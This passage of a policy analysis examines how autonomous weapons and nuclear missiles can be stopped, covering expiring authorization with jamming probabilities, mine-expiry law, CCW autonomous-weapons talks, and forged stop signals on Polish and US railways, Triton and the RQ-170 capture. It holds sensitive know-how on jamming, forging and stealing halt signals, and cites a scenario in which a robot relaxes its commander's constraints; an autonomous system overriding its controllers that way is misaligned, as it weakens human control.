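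Their case is stronger on forged orders than on jamming. They mention spread-spectrum transmission and interference rejection but do not calculate what a jammer would need. Satellite navigation is a mixed example, because its signals use spread spectrum and armies still routinely jam them. The article does not discuss Frankel's disable code, so during a deliberate war their missiles would depend on the secrecy of the key until impact. They recognize that the device is only as trustworthy as its microchips and call for better supply-chain protection.

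Von Hippel made a similar complaint in the same month. He wrote that the probability of a leaked destruct code could be made "infinitesimal", citing Frankel. But Frankel's figures show only that guessing the code is nearly hopeless. Frankel's disable code would be unnecessary if he had thought theft of the destruct code equally unlikely.

No detailed public reply to Allen and Levin seems to have appeared, but von Hippel received one after writing that no system existed to deal with a mistaken or unauthorized launch. Costlow (2024), an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, answered in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs* that launch centres can send orders to inhibit a launch, and that the Air Force uses manual locks and safing pins and regularly studies how an unauthorized launch might happen. These are serious safeguards, but they all work before the missile leaves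 the silo, and Costlow does not address the lack of a destruct device.

The government has studied the question at least once since Frankel's article. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organization that works to reduce nuclear risks, describes one such review in its *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). Defense Secretary Richard Cheney commissioned the review, and former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick chaired the committee. The committee had to consider whether postlaunch destruct devices were desirable and feasible for all American nuclear weapons, and it had a study group on remote destruct.

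That group arrived at five options, called passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source. NTI's summary gives only the names, but "active destruct" presumably resembles Frankel's design, and "active enable" may mean a weapon that stays harmless unless it receives a signal in flight. If both readings are right, jamming would cause a missed halt under active destruct and a false halt under active enable.

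The committee's conclusions on these options remain classified, and NTI found very little public information about what the Pentagon did with them. The Pentagon did adopt the review's other main proposal, coded locks for the nuclear weapons on submarines, and finished installing them in 1996 or 1997. The public record does not explain the different outcomes, but part of the reason may be that a lock that prevents launch gives an enemy no new way to destroy a missile in flight.

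Congress worked with NTI on a requirement for another independent review of nuclear weapons safety and security, and included it in the defense act for 2022. The reviewers finished in 2024 and Congress received a briefing, but NTI does not say in its public account whether the reviewers considered postlaunch destruct.

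## The case for permission that expires by itself

A stop code works only if it reaches the weapon, so an enemy with a strong jammer can block it without knowing the code. The enemy cannot block a halt that happens when permission expires, because that halt requires no message. The commander gives each drone authority to attack until a set time, and her transmitter keeps sending renewals that postpone that time. To stop the drones, she stops renewing, and each drone goes to its safe state when its permission runs out.

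Let *T* be the length of time that each renewal allows. If the drone's clock and stopping mechanism work, the drone is certain to halt within *T* of its owner's last renewal, whatever the enemy does to the radio. To cause a false halt, the enemy has to block every renewal for the whole of *T*, because a single one that gets through restarts the period.

A jammed drone still cannot receive its owner's orders, so it risks a missed halt until the permission period *T* ends and a false halt afterwards. But a missed halt can last no longer than *T*, and a false halt is harder for the enemy to cause because the jamming must last until *T* ends. American bombers in 1958 used a simpler version, in which the crew needed permission once, at a fixed point on the route.

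Renewals need authentication, since a forged one would keep the drone attacking. Each renewal must also state when the permission ends, such as 18:00, instead of granting "six more hours". Otherwise an enemy could record a renewal while blocking it from the drone, then play it five hours later to keep the drone attacking long after its owner wanted it to stop. An enemy who steals the renewal key can also keep drones attacking, but can't use the key to stop them if they accept only messages that extend their permission.

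### Thirty-six chances to renew

Suppose the commander's transmitter sends a renewal every 10 minutes, and each one has a 0.1 probability of getting through the jamming. If the renewals succeed or fail independently, the probability that *n* in a row all fail is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. With a *T* of 1 hour, the enemy has to block 6 renewals, and succeeds with probability 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.53. With a *T* of 6 hours, it has to block 36, and the probability falls to about 0.02.

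In exchange for the longer limit, the owner accepts that the halt may come up to 6 hours after she decides to stop. The delay is usually shorter under jamming, because the last renewal to get through is on average already about an hour and a half old when she decides. An enemy who jams the renewals before a ceasefire therefore makes the halt come sooner.

The figure of 0.02 covers a single period of 6 hours. If the jamming continues indefinitely, a long enough run of failures will eventually occur. The average wait for *n* failures in a row is (0.9<sup>−*n*</sup> − 1)/0.1 renewals, which gives the last column of this table.

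| *T* | Renewals the enemy must block in a row | Probability that all of them fail | Average time until permission lapses under constant jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 | 0.53 | 88 minutes |
| 6 hours | 36 | 0.02 | 3 days |
| 12 hours | 72 | 0.0005 | 137 days |
| 24 hours | 144 | 0.0000003 | 740 years |

Doubling *T* from 6 to 12 hours delays the latest possible halt by 6 hours, but the weapon lasts about 45 times as long under jamming. This is because endurance grows exponentially with *T*, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. The figure of 740 years is not credible, since it depends entirely on the assumption of independence, but the difference in growth explains why the idea is attractive.

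The same assumption gives a formula for choosing *T*. Let *c* be the expected harm from each extra hour of delay, and *F* the harm from a false halt. The probability of a lapse is roughly e<sup>−*aT*</sup>, where *a* is 0.63 per hour in this example. The total expected harm, *cT* + *F*e<sup>−*aT*</sup>, is smallest when *T* = ln(*aF*/*c*)/*a*. If a false halt is 100 times as bad as an hour's delay, the best limit is about 6.6 hours, and if it is 10,000 times as bad, about 13.8 hours. Two officers whose estimates differed this much would choose limits that differ by a factor of only about two.

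An owner can also send ordinary stop orders while she waits. If they go out every 10 minutes and face the same jamming, the probability that at least one gets through is 0.47 within an hour and 0.85 within three hours. A drone that receives none of them still stops when its permission ends. But adding a stop order brings back a code that an enemy could steal and use to stop the force.

### When the renewals fail together

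A success rate of 0.1 could mean that the jammer lets through a random tenth of all messages, or that it blocks everything on nine days out of ten and breaks down on the tenth. A drone with a 6-hour limit loses its permission with probability 0.02 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, where a 24-hour limit is no better. Real jamming presumably falls somewhere in between, because trucks move and drones pass behind hills. Two renewals sent a minute apart will often both get through or both fail, which is less likely for two sent hours apart.

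Sending renewals more often therefore helps less than the formula predicts. If renewals went out once a minute and each had an independent 0.9 chance of being blocked, the chance that all 60 in an hour were blocked would be 0.9<sup>60</sup>, or about 0.002. But if a single truck on a hill is blocking all of them, the sixtieth attempt has little more chance of getting through than the first. The owner gains more by varying the attempts. She can change frequency, use a satellite or send an aircraft to the other side of the valley, and the drone can climb or fly back towards its own lines to listen. A longer *T* leaves more time to try these.

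The timing should also be unpredictable. If each renewal lasts one second and follows a fixed schedule, the enemy needs to jam for only 36 seconds in 6 hours. If the times follow a secret pattern stored in the drone, the enemy has to jam for all 21,600 seconds, which gives the owner 6 hours to locate and attack the jammer.

### A clock the enemy cannot shift

Computer scientists call this kind of permission a lease. Cary Gray and David Cheriton of Stanford University introduced the term in *Leases* (1989), a paper about computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. Before a file is changed, the server has to get approval from every computer holding a copy, or someone will keep working with an old version. If one of those computers has crashed or the network has failed, the server could wait forever.

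In Gray and Cheriton's design, a file server grants each holder of a copy a lease, which lets the holder use that copy for a fixed term without asking the server. If the server cannot reach a holder, it waits for the lease to expire before changing the file, because after that the holder may no longer rely on the old copy. A shorter term reduces this wait but requires more messages. For the file system they studied, a term of about ten seconds achieved most of the possible reduction in messages.

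The server is in the same position as a commander who cannot reach her drones, but its mistakes do much less harm. If a computer's lease expires too early, it can request another, while a drone may have abandoned an attack. Gray and Cheriton designed leases to handle crashes and lost messages, and had no reason to consider an opponent who would try to block every renewal.

The analysis of clock errors in leases applies directly to weapons. If a lease holder's clock runs slow, the holder keeps using its copy of the data after the lease has ended by the server's clock. If the holder's clock runs fast, the only effect is some extra messages. In a weapon, a slow clock causes a missed halt and a fast one causes a false halt, and an enemy may want either.

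If a drone sets its clock by satellite navigation signals, an enemy can shift the clock by forging those signals. The drone can avoid this by counting the hours itself. A quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is wrong by less than half a second after 6 hours. The designer must also ensure that the count survives a loss of power, or that a restart ends the permission. Otherwise, a brief power cut could give the drone another 6 hours.

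### Mines that make themselves harmless

States have written expiry into the law of mines, which usually have no radio to receive an order. Mines laid by both navies during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking merchant ships and fishing boats after the peace. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them". This is a permission with a *T* of 1 hour and no renewals. An hour is long enough for a fleeing ship to drop mines in front of its pursuer, but too short for the mines to drift far into a shipping lane.

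Anchored mines follow a different rule. They must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, so the mooring cable serves as a link whose loss causes an immediate stop. The convention left large gaps, because states that did not yet have mines that met these rules had only to convert their stocks as soon as possible, and the rules applied only if every country in the war had joined.

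The modern standard for landmines is in Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). No more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand outside marked and guarded areas. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and sets no percentages.

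If an army scatters 10,000 anti-personnel mines, the protocol allows up to 1,000 to remain after 30 days and up to 10 to still work after 120. Assuming self-destruction and self-deactivation fail independently, the backup, self-deactivation, can fail in at most one in 100 of the mines that did not destroy themselves. The protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential part, such as a battery. A battery is a sensible choice because it runs down without a clock or a signal, and the mine cannot fire without it.

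A mine with a fixed life uses no renewals that an enemy could jam or forge. But the owner has to choose *T* when laying the mine and cannot change it afterwards. If a ceasefire begins on the second day, the mines may remain live for four more weeks. Expiry does not protect a child who steps on a mine during that time. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans all anti-personnel mines for its members, including those that destroy themselves.

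### Limits that humanitarian groups want

Humanitarian organizations want time limits on autonomous weapons too. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the CCW talks on 1 September, Human Rights Watch supported restrictions on the scale of an operation, the type of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements. It also supported an ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon.

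The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, took much the same view in August. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the rest to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The longer a weapon operates on old instructions, the more likely such a change becomes. A tank stays a military target, so a weapon that attacks only tanks could have a longer *T* with less risk to civilians, although a truce would still make its attacks unwanted.

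In the debate that followed, the ICRC's delegate reasoned that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly, according to an automatic transcript of the session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Limits loaded before launch suit that standard well because they still apply if the radio stops working.

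### What the CCW talks have agreed

The CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) had already taken a step toward permission that expires. Its 2023 report called on states to limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft as of 18 December, proposes that states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously. They should also ensure that such weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization.

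Because the draft says "and/or", a state could comply with only a radio-operated off switch, which an enemy can jam, or only a timer, which would leave the commander unable to stop the weapon early. With both, the commander could stop the weapon promptly while the link worked, and the timer would eventually stop it if the link failed. The draft doesn't specify a number of hours, so even a very long timer might comply.

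The group kept revising the text. The United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists a new version in June, draft reports in July and September, and a final report. The Human Rights Watch statement shows that when the last session began, the draft still included the ability to deactivate or neutralize a weapon.

At that session, Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. In air defense, threats arrive within seconds, which would leave a human no time to intervene. A time limit avoids this difficulty because nobody has to act during the attack. The ICRC's delegate called the measures a minimum and noted that they set no maximum area or duration. Canada's delegate did not regard them as cumulative obligations, which would leave states free to choose among them.

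The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The chair described the result at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He mentioned a requirement for control and human judgment, with measures for exercising them, but not self-destruction or deactivation. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The December wording is therefore good evidence of what states were discussing, but not of what they finally accepted.

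Even the adopted text has limited force. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said for the record shortly before the adoption that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant direct human control. Russia's delegate later said that states should decide for themselves how to exercise control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

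The CCW's Review Conference in November did not begin that negotiation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that the 128 member countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons, and the experts will report back in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. For now, each state chooses its own *T*, and the Pentagon's directive sets no maximum.

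### Long campaigns and long errors

A limit of a few hours may suit a raid but fail in a siege. In the example above, a 6-hour permission lapses after about three days of constant jamming, so a force that promptly renewed it after each lapse would still lose it about ten times a month. If the jamming is perfect, the permission lapses after 6 hours. The enemy can also plan around the limit. If all the weapons take their renewals from the same broadcast, they stop together, and an enemy that starts jamming at midnight knows it can advance at 6 a.m.

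Renewing permissions by hand partly solves this problem. A ground robot that returns every day for fuel can receive a new permission through a cable, which no radio jammer can block. *T* then has to cover only the robot's longest absence, however long the campaign lasts. This method doesn't work for mines or for robots that have to stay out for weeks.

Short missions pose a different problem. If the twenty drones over the valley fly for an hour, a 6-hour permission never expires in flight, so the commander cannot stop them by withholding renewals. She could set *T* to 20 minutes and renew every minute. With the same probabilities as before, all 20 renewals would fail with probability 0.12 if the failures were independent. Independence is least plausible here, because a single jammer could block all 20 renewals by working for only 20 minutes. Expiring permission is better suited to slow forces,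 such as sentry guns or patrol boats, than to small attack drones.

A long limit has the opposite fault, because a weapon that attacks the wrong targets could continue for 6 hours after its owner notices. If a ceasefire is agreed well in advance, the commander can make every permission end when the truce begins. With only 2 hours' notice, permissions she has already granted could run up to 4 hours into the truce. She can issue shorter permissions once talks begin, but the older ones remain valid unless a replacement gets through.

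A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage more directly. A sentry gun's permission could end after 6 hours or three engagements, whichever came first. The gun can count its own engagements, so the cap needs neither a link nor an accurate clock. At the September session, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked to restore a reference to the number of engagements, and the ICRC supported them. But a low cap could leave a defensive weapon useless against a large attack, and an enemy could use up the permitted engagements with cheap decoys.

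Expired weapons may also remain dangerous. A landmine with a dead battery still contains its explosive and looks the same as a live one, so clearance teams have to treat it as live and farmers cannot safely plough around it. A drone whose permission expires in flight still carries its warhead and has to land or crash somewhere.

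## Which attack an enemy would choose

Whether an enemy prefers a false halt or a missed halt depends mainly on whom the weapon hurts while it keeps operating. A country under attack gains when the attacking drones stop, whether or not their owner ordered it, so it has good reason to forge a stop order, steal the code for one, or jam drones that stop when they lose contact. It has little reason to block a genuine stop order, because the drones would then go on destroying its vehicles.

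During the battle, the enemy in the valley wants the twenty drones to stop and their commander does not. Once there is a ceasefire, both sides usually want them to stop. The enemy could still jam the halt order to get the commander's side blamed for breaking the truce, but it would lose its own soldiers and vehicles.

In the earlier example, the owner wants to call off 20 of 1,000 missions, and jamming hits those 20 at the same rate as the other 980. An enemy that wants drones to stop would instead aim most of its jamming at the 980, while an enemy that wants to wreck a truce would aim most of it at the 20.

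| Share of missions the enemy jams | Wanted missions that lose contact | Called-off missions that lose contact | How many times worse a missed halt must be to justify stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of both kinds | 588 | 12 | 49 |
| 60% of wanted, 6% of called-off | 588 | 1.2 | 490 |
| 6% of wanted, 60% of called-off | 58.8 | 12 | 4.9 |

The jammed drone still cannot determine which day it is. But if the enemy jams mainly in battle, a designer can assume that when a drone receives no signal, its owner probably wants it to continue. The threshold differs a hundredfold between the last two rows, although the enemy could use the same jammer in both.

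These percentages are invented, and real ones would depend partly on the designer's choice. If the drones stop when the channel goes silent, jamming saves the enemy's vehicles, so the enemy will jam as much as it can during a battle. If the drones carry on, jamming doesn't protect anything from them, and the enemy has to forge the halt order, steal the code or shoot the drones down. Any jamming that still occurs probably has another purpose, and it may continue on the day of a ceasefire.

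### When someone would block a real stop

Jamming done for other purposes is probably the most common reason a genuine stop order gets lost. Armies jam to hide their movements or to defeat radio-controlled drones, as both sides do in Ukraine, and the same noise can block a recall. Soldiers who doubt that a truce will hold may leave their jammers running through its first hours, when the other side needs to call off its drones. Negotiators could reduce this danger by agreeing on a frequency that both armies leave clear.

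Some attackers want the force to continue. A third country or armed group that wants to prolong the fighting between two others gains from every strike after a ceasefire. It would need a transmitter within range, but it would not share a defending army's reason for holding back, because the strikes would not hit its own people.

A mutinous officer on the owner's side, like General Ripper in Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*, can block a recall without jamming by keeping the recall code to himself. Splitting the code among several centres, as Frankel suggested, protects against such an officer better than a stronger radio would.

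If a weapon began attacking its owner's side, as the Patriot system did in 2003, an enemy would also want it to continue. An enemy that noticed such a fault in a distant weapon, or had caused it with decoys, would want to jam the order to stop. Stopping when the signal is lost works well for the owner in this case, because the jamming itself would end the attack.

### A stray missile and the country it is heading for

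Suppose a nuclear missile launches by accident from an American silo towards Russia, carrying the postlaunch destruct device that Frankel proposed. Russia would want the destruct order to arrive whether it believed the launch was accidental or deliberate, since a warhead is approaching either way. It would therefore have no reason to jam Frankel's 12-watt satellite link, even though jamming it would be easy.

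Russia might still block the order unintentionally, for example with jammers it keeps running to confuse satellite-guided weapons. The two governments could agree in advance on frequencies to keep clear in such an emergency. Sharing a frequency would not reveal the code, but in a deliberate war it would help Russia jam the disable code that switches off the destruct system.

Russia would want American missiles to destroy themselves in a deliberate war too, so it would have reason to steal the destruct codes beforehand. That makes theft a more serious threat to this kind of halt channel than jamming the destruct order. General Power was therefore right to worry about enemy agents, whether or not his conclusion was correct.

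An officer who launched the missile without permission or a third country that hoped for a war would be most likely to block a genuine destruct order. The officer could misuse the disable code or cut off the control centre, while the third country would need a jammer that could reach the missile in flight.

### False stop signals on Polish railways

The best public evidence of how people attack stop systems comes from civilian ones. Polish trains have an emergency system called radio-stop, which lets railway staff who see a danger send a radio signal that brakes the trains within range. The receiver does not check who sent the signal, so staff can stop a train without first finding a code, but so can an outsider with cheap radio equipment.

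On the night of 25–26 August 2023, somebody used the signal to stop more than 20 trains near Szczecin, in north-western Poland. Traffic resumed about two and a half hours later, but another false signal stopped trains between Warsaw and Białystok that Sunday, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reports that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed over the weekend, in at least four regions. Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* reports that false signals stopped another 25 trains on the following Tuesday.

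Whoever sent the signals also broadcast the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. Brussels Signal's *Polish rail traffic disrupted by rogue radio signal with Russian national anthem* (2023) reports that the Szczecin incident did not endanger passengers.

Russia had a plausible motive, because Western aid to Ukraine passes through Poland by rail. Stanisław Żaryn, a Polish security official, said Russia was making such attempts with Belarus, according to Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways*. But police arrested two Polish men in Białystok, one of them a serving police officer. ASIS International's *Polish Pranksters or Russian Saboteurs* noted soon afterwards that the authorities had not said whether the incidents were a prank or Russian interference. A prankster could also have played the anthem, so it does not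 settle the question.

Catching a sender can take a lot of work. In what may be a separate case, five Polish agencies worked together to arrest a man as he tried to stop yet another train. Officers found radio equipment when they searched him and his home, according to the internal security agency (ABW) notice *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office had already reported in 2018 that the railway recorded 1,873 unauthorized signals between the start of 2012 and the middle of 2017. Radio-stop prevented 58 accidents in the same period, or one for about every 32 unauthorized signals. The insecure system was therefore worth having if an accident was more than 32 times as bad as the disruption from one false signal, which seems very likely. An army could not rely on this comparison, because an enemy would send false signals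 when they would do the most damage.

Frequent false stops also give an attacker cover. Railway accident investigators counted 706 uses of radio-stop in 2021 and could not identify the sender in 460 of them. A single hostile signal among these would have been hard to notice.

Accidental faults could still disrupt the railway more than the forged stop signals did. In March 2022, a failure of electronic traffic control systems led the railway to cancel 457 trains and delay 1,328. *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, by Zubrzycka-Wasil, summarizes an official audit of this breakdown and the unauthorized stop signals of 2020–2023. The auditors concluded that the minister responsible had not ensured that the railways' crisis management system worked effectively.

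Zubrzycka-Wasil also describes a case outside the audit in which the suspected attacker was a supplier. A maintenance company hired hackers to find out why trains it had serviced would not run, although they seemed to be in working order. The hackers found software that could immobilize a train after it had spent more than ten days at a workshop run by one of the manufacturer's competitors. They suspected that the manufacturer had done this deliberately to win back repair contracts, which the manufacturer denies. If they were right, the attacker did not need to forge a radio message to cause these false halts, because it had written the trains' software.

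### A slow replacement

Poland's remedy for forged stop signals is GSM-R, a digital railway radio based on mobile phone technology. PKP PLK (2024), the company that manages the tracks, accused the contractors installing it of creating difficulties instead of looking for solutions. At the time, government lawyers were mediating over the scope of the work and the deadline.

The first sections entered full service in December 2025, more than two years after the Szczecin incident. Further sections began trial operation in February 2026, bringing the total to about 1,500 kilometres, according to PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026). PKP PLK expects the new radio to greatly reduce the risk of unauthorized alarm signals, which it calls one of the old system's main flaws.

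Those sections make up roughly 11 per cent of the whole program, which covers about 14,000 kilometres and costs more than 3 billion zlotys (about €710 million). Railway PRO's *Poland completes installation of GSM-R on the Central Railway Line* reports that testing on that line, which runs south from Warsaw, was due to start in August 2026.

The new radio will also carry data for a system that supervises drivers and automatically stops a train that goes too fast. Railways can set this system to brake a train that has received no message for a certain time. With that setting, a jammer could cause false halts on lines where an attacker previously had to forge a signal, because the old radio-stop lets trains keep running when they receive none.

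### Brake commands to the back of a train

Many American freight trains have a radio device on the last car that reports to the locomotive and can apply the brakes from the rear. This helps when a blockage in the air pipe keeps the driver's braking from reaching the last cars. Either the air pipe or the radio can trigger the brakes (a 1-of-2 rule), so the radio makes missed halts less likely but also gives an attacker another way to cause a false one.

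In July 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned that an attacker could forge these brake commands. Its advisory, *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), identifies the flaw as CVE-2025-1727 and lists every version of the protocol as affected. Each message carries a checksum, a short number calculated from its contents, which reveals errors caused by noise. The calculation uses no secret key, so an attacker can calculate a correct checksum for a forged message.

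A forged command could stop a train suddenly or, in CISA's words, "induce brake failure", so an attacker might be able to cause either a false halt or a missed one. CISA knew of no case in which anyone had used the flaw. An attacker cannot exploit it remotely and needs a radio transmitter within range of the train, which makes it much harder to stop trains across a whole country at once.

The Association of American Railroads, whose electronics committee maintains the protocol, is pursuing new equipment and protocols to replace the old devices. Its committees are looking into ways to reduce the risk in the meantime. The agency's advisory, last revised in September 2025, gives no date for the replacement. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, has said no software fix is currently planned because the weakness is in the protocol. According to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*,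 the industry had known about the problem for 20 years.

A shared protocol is slow to replace because the device at the back of a train has to understand whichever locomotive is at the front. Until every locomotive can send authenticated commands, a railway must either keep old and new equipment apart or let new devices accept the old commands. Accepting the old commands keeps the trains running, but an attacker can still forge them. Allied armies that share a halt channel could face the same choice.

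### A refinery that stopped by accident

In 2017, intruders used malware known as Triton to attack the emergency shutdown system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which E&E News identifies as Petro Rabigh. The system's controllers monitor the plant for dangerous conditions and shut the process down automatically if enough of them detect one. If the shutdown system fails when it is needed, the plant can explode or release toxic gas, so the intruders could do the most harm by causing a missed halt.

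The US Department of Justice, in *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, accuses an employee of a Russian defense ministry research institute of helping to design the Triton malware, which was allegedly designed to make the safety system unsafe while the system appeared to work normally. The accusation is unproven, but it fits the technical evidence about what Triton could do.

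*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the intruders had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety controllers. They infected at least six controllers, all left in the mode that allows reprogramming. But the malware contained mistakes. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into its safe state.

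The attack had already caused one shutdown, in June. Specialists from Schneider Electric, the manufacturer, examined the suspect controller in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, so the plant restarted. On the evening of 4 August, two shutdown systems took part of the plant offline while control room engineers saw nothing wrong. This time investigators found the malware, and the plant stayed down for more than a week.

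Stopping in this way protected the plant. The first stop did not expose the intruders, because everyone treated it as an ordinary fault, but the second did. Jeffries and colleagues recommend training operators to consider a cyber attack when a safety system fails for no clear reason.

A weapon that stopped when it detected tampering would also warn its owner, but stopping would give an enemy the false halt it wanted. If the drones over the valley stopped during a battle, their commander could not spend a week examining them. The warning would be more useful if it came during an exercise, before the enemy was ready to attack.

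People familiar with the investigation told E&E News that the intruders had probably not meant to cause the August shutdown and were keeping their access for the right moment. An enemy with a stolen military stop code would have a similar reason to wait, because the owner would know to change the code after it was used once. Years without a false halt are therefore weak evidence that nobody has captured the channel.

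Schneider released a corrected version of the controller's software in June 2018, but the FBI warned in March 2022 that older versions remained in use. The FBI's advice includes isolating safety systems from other networks, locking controllers in cabinets and raising an alarm whenever a controller's key switch is in the programming position. Jeffries and colleagues also favor mechanical protection such as pressure relief valves, which malware cannot rewrite. A weapon's equivalent would be a fixed operating life, like that of a self-deactivating mine.

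### How far the civilian cases apply to weapons

The Polish and American railway systems had no authentication, so their weakness is little evidence about a missile whose receiver checks a secret code. It does suggest what happens when designers prepare for accidents but not for attackers. Designers of cheap drones built from civilian parts could make the same mistake, and an army that has bought thousands of these drones might need years to replace their receivers. An army can order its own units to change equipment, which may be harder for a railway association, but it may also have to keep using the old receivers during a war.

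None of the three attacks or warnings involved someone jamming a genuine stop order. The civilian cases therefore cannot show how often an enemy would do so during a truce, and the 6 per cent in the earlier table remains a guess. Evidence of heavy jamming in an ordinary battle would not supply that figure either, because it depends on whether the jamming continues when both armies have orders to stop.

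There is little public evidence about attacks on military halt channels. An army that admitted its halt channel had been successfully attacked would reveal to other enemies that its weapons can be stopped, and an attacker that announced its success would lose a useful method. The lack of well-documented cases is therefore a poor guide to how often such attacks happen.

In December 2011, Iran displayed an unarmed American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone that looked almost undamaged. An Iranian engineer told an American newspaper that Iranian forces had jammed its control link, which made it switch to autopilot, and then fed it false position signals so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base. American officials disputed this and blamed a malfunction. If the engineer's account is right, the Iranians did not need to forge an order to stop, because jamming triggered the drone's automatic return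 to base and the false signals diverted it.

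## Whether a stopped weapon is a safe weapon

If the Iranian engineer's account is right, Iran captured the RQ-170 while it was doing what its designers considered safe, flying home after losing contact. Fail-safe design assumes that a weapon has a state like this, in which it does little harm while nobody controls it. The weapon must be able to reach that state after a fault and stay there until contact returns. Many weapons cannot do both, whereas a truck with a burst air line usually can, because its brakes stop it and hold it in place until a mechanic arrives.

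The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends that an unmanned system revert to a safe state if it unexpectedly loses contact for a set time, but it gives two conflicting definitions of that state. The glossary defines it as a state in which the system can do no harm to humans or anything else. The main text defines it as a state with an acceptable risk for the current task and surroundings, so "weapons armed" is unsafe before deployment but safe, "except to the enemy", when engaging a target. If an air defense gun's communications were jammed, a designer who followed the glossary would have it switch off, while one who followed the main text might leave it firing.

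The word "fail-safe" is just as unsettled. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that publications on automated driving widely use it without defining it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military AI, uses "a fail-safe" for the autonomy software that completes a drone's mission after jamming cuts off the operator. In this report's terms, that software makes the force fail-operational.

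### Four weapons that lose contact

A ground robot is the most like the truck because it can brake, hold its fire and wait. It still needs a brake that works without the radio. One example in the US Department of Defense guide is a vehicle that loses contact and keeps rolling downhill into people or other vehicles. An enemy may also capture a robot that waits in the open.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a scenario in which a robot carrying an unconscious soldier away from a battle enters an area without radio contact. The soldier could die if the robot stopped there, so it relaxes some of its commander's constraints and drives on. The paper calls this a failsafe action too.

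An aircraft can hold its fire immediately, but it cannot stay in the air for long. It has to reach a place on its own where it can land or crash without hurting anyone. In another example from the US Department of Defense, an aircraft loses its link and flies out of range because nobody stored a return point. An aircraft that returns may still be armed. Some targets are too far away for a return flight, so the guide recommends letting operators choose other places for the aircraft to land or destroy itself. Boats can have similar trouble. One unmanned boat entered its preset safe state when a steering cable snapped, and it spun in circles until it ran out of fuel.

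An air defense battery can stop instantly, but stopping is dangerous if missiles are on their way. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, notes that the United States has for decades had defenses that use lethal force automatically, such as the Phalanx gun on warships. If such a gun stopped during an attack, the crew it protects could die within seconds. With no attack under way and airliners overhead, the gun would be much safer switched off.

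A nuclear deterrent can also stop safely, but perhaps not for long. Being unable to launch missiles harms nobody on an ordinary day, and a submarine that receives no messages can usually stay hidden and wait. The danger grows if an enemy learns that the force has stopped and that its owner cannot restart it in time. A false halt may do no harm if it lasts an hour and goes unnoticed, but one that the enemy caused could leave the country open to attack. The opposite failure, in which a real halt order does not stop the force, could start a nuclear war.

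### How sure the designer needs to be

The earlier comparison of a missed halt with a false one also shows how likely it must be that the owner wants a stop. Let *a* be that probability when the weapon hears nothing, *C*<sub>stop</sub> the cost of a false halt and *C*<sub>run</sub> the cost of a missed one. Stopping is better when:

*a* > *C*<sub>stop</sub> / (*C*<sub>stop</sub> + *C*<sub>run</sub>)

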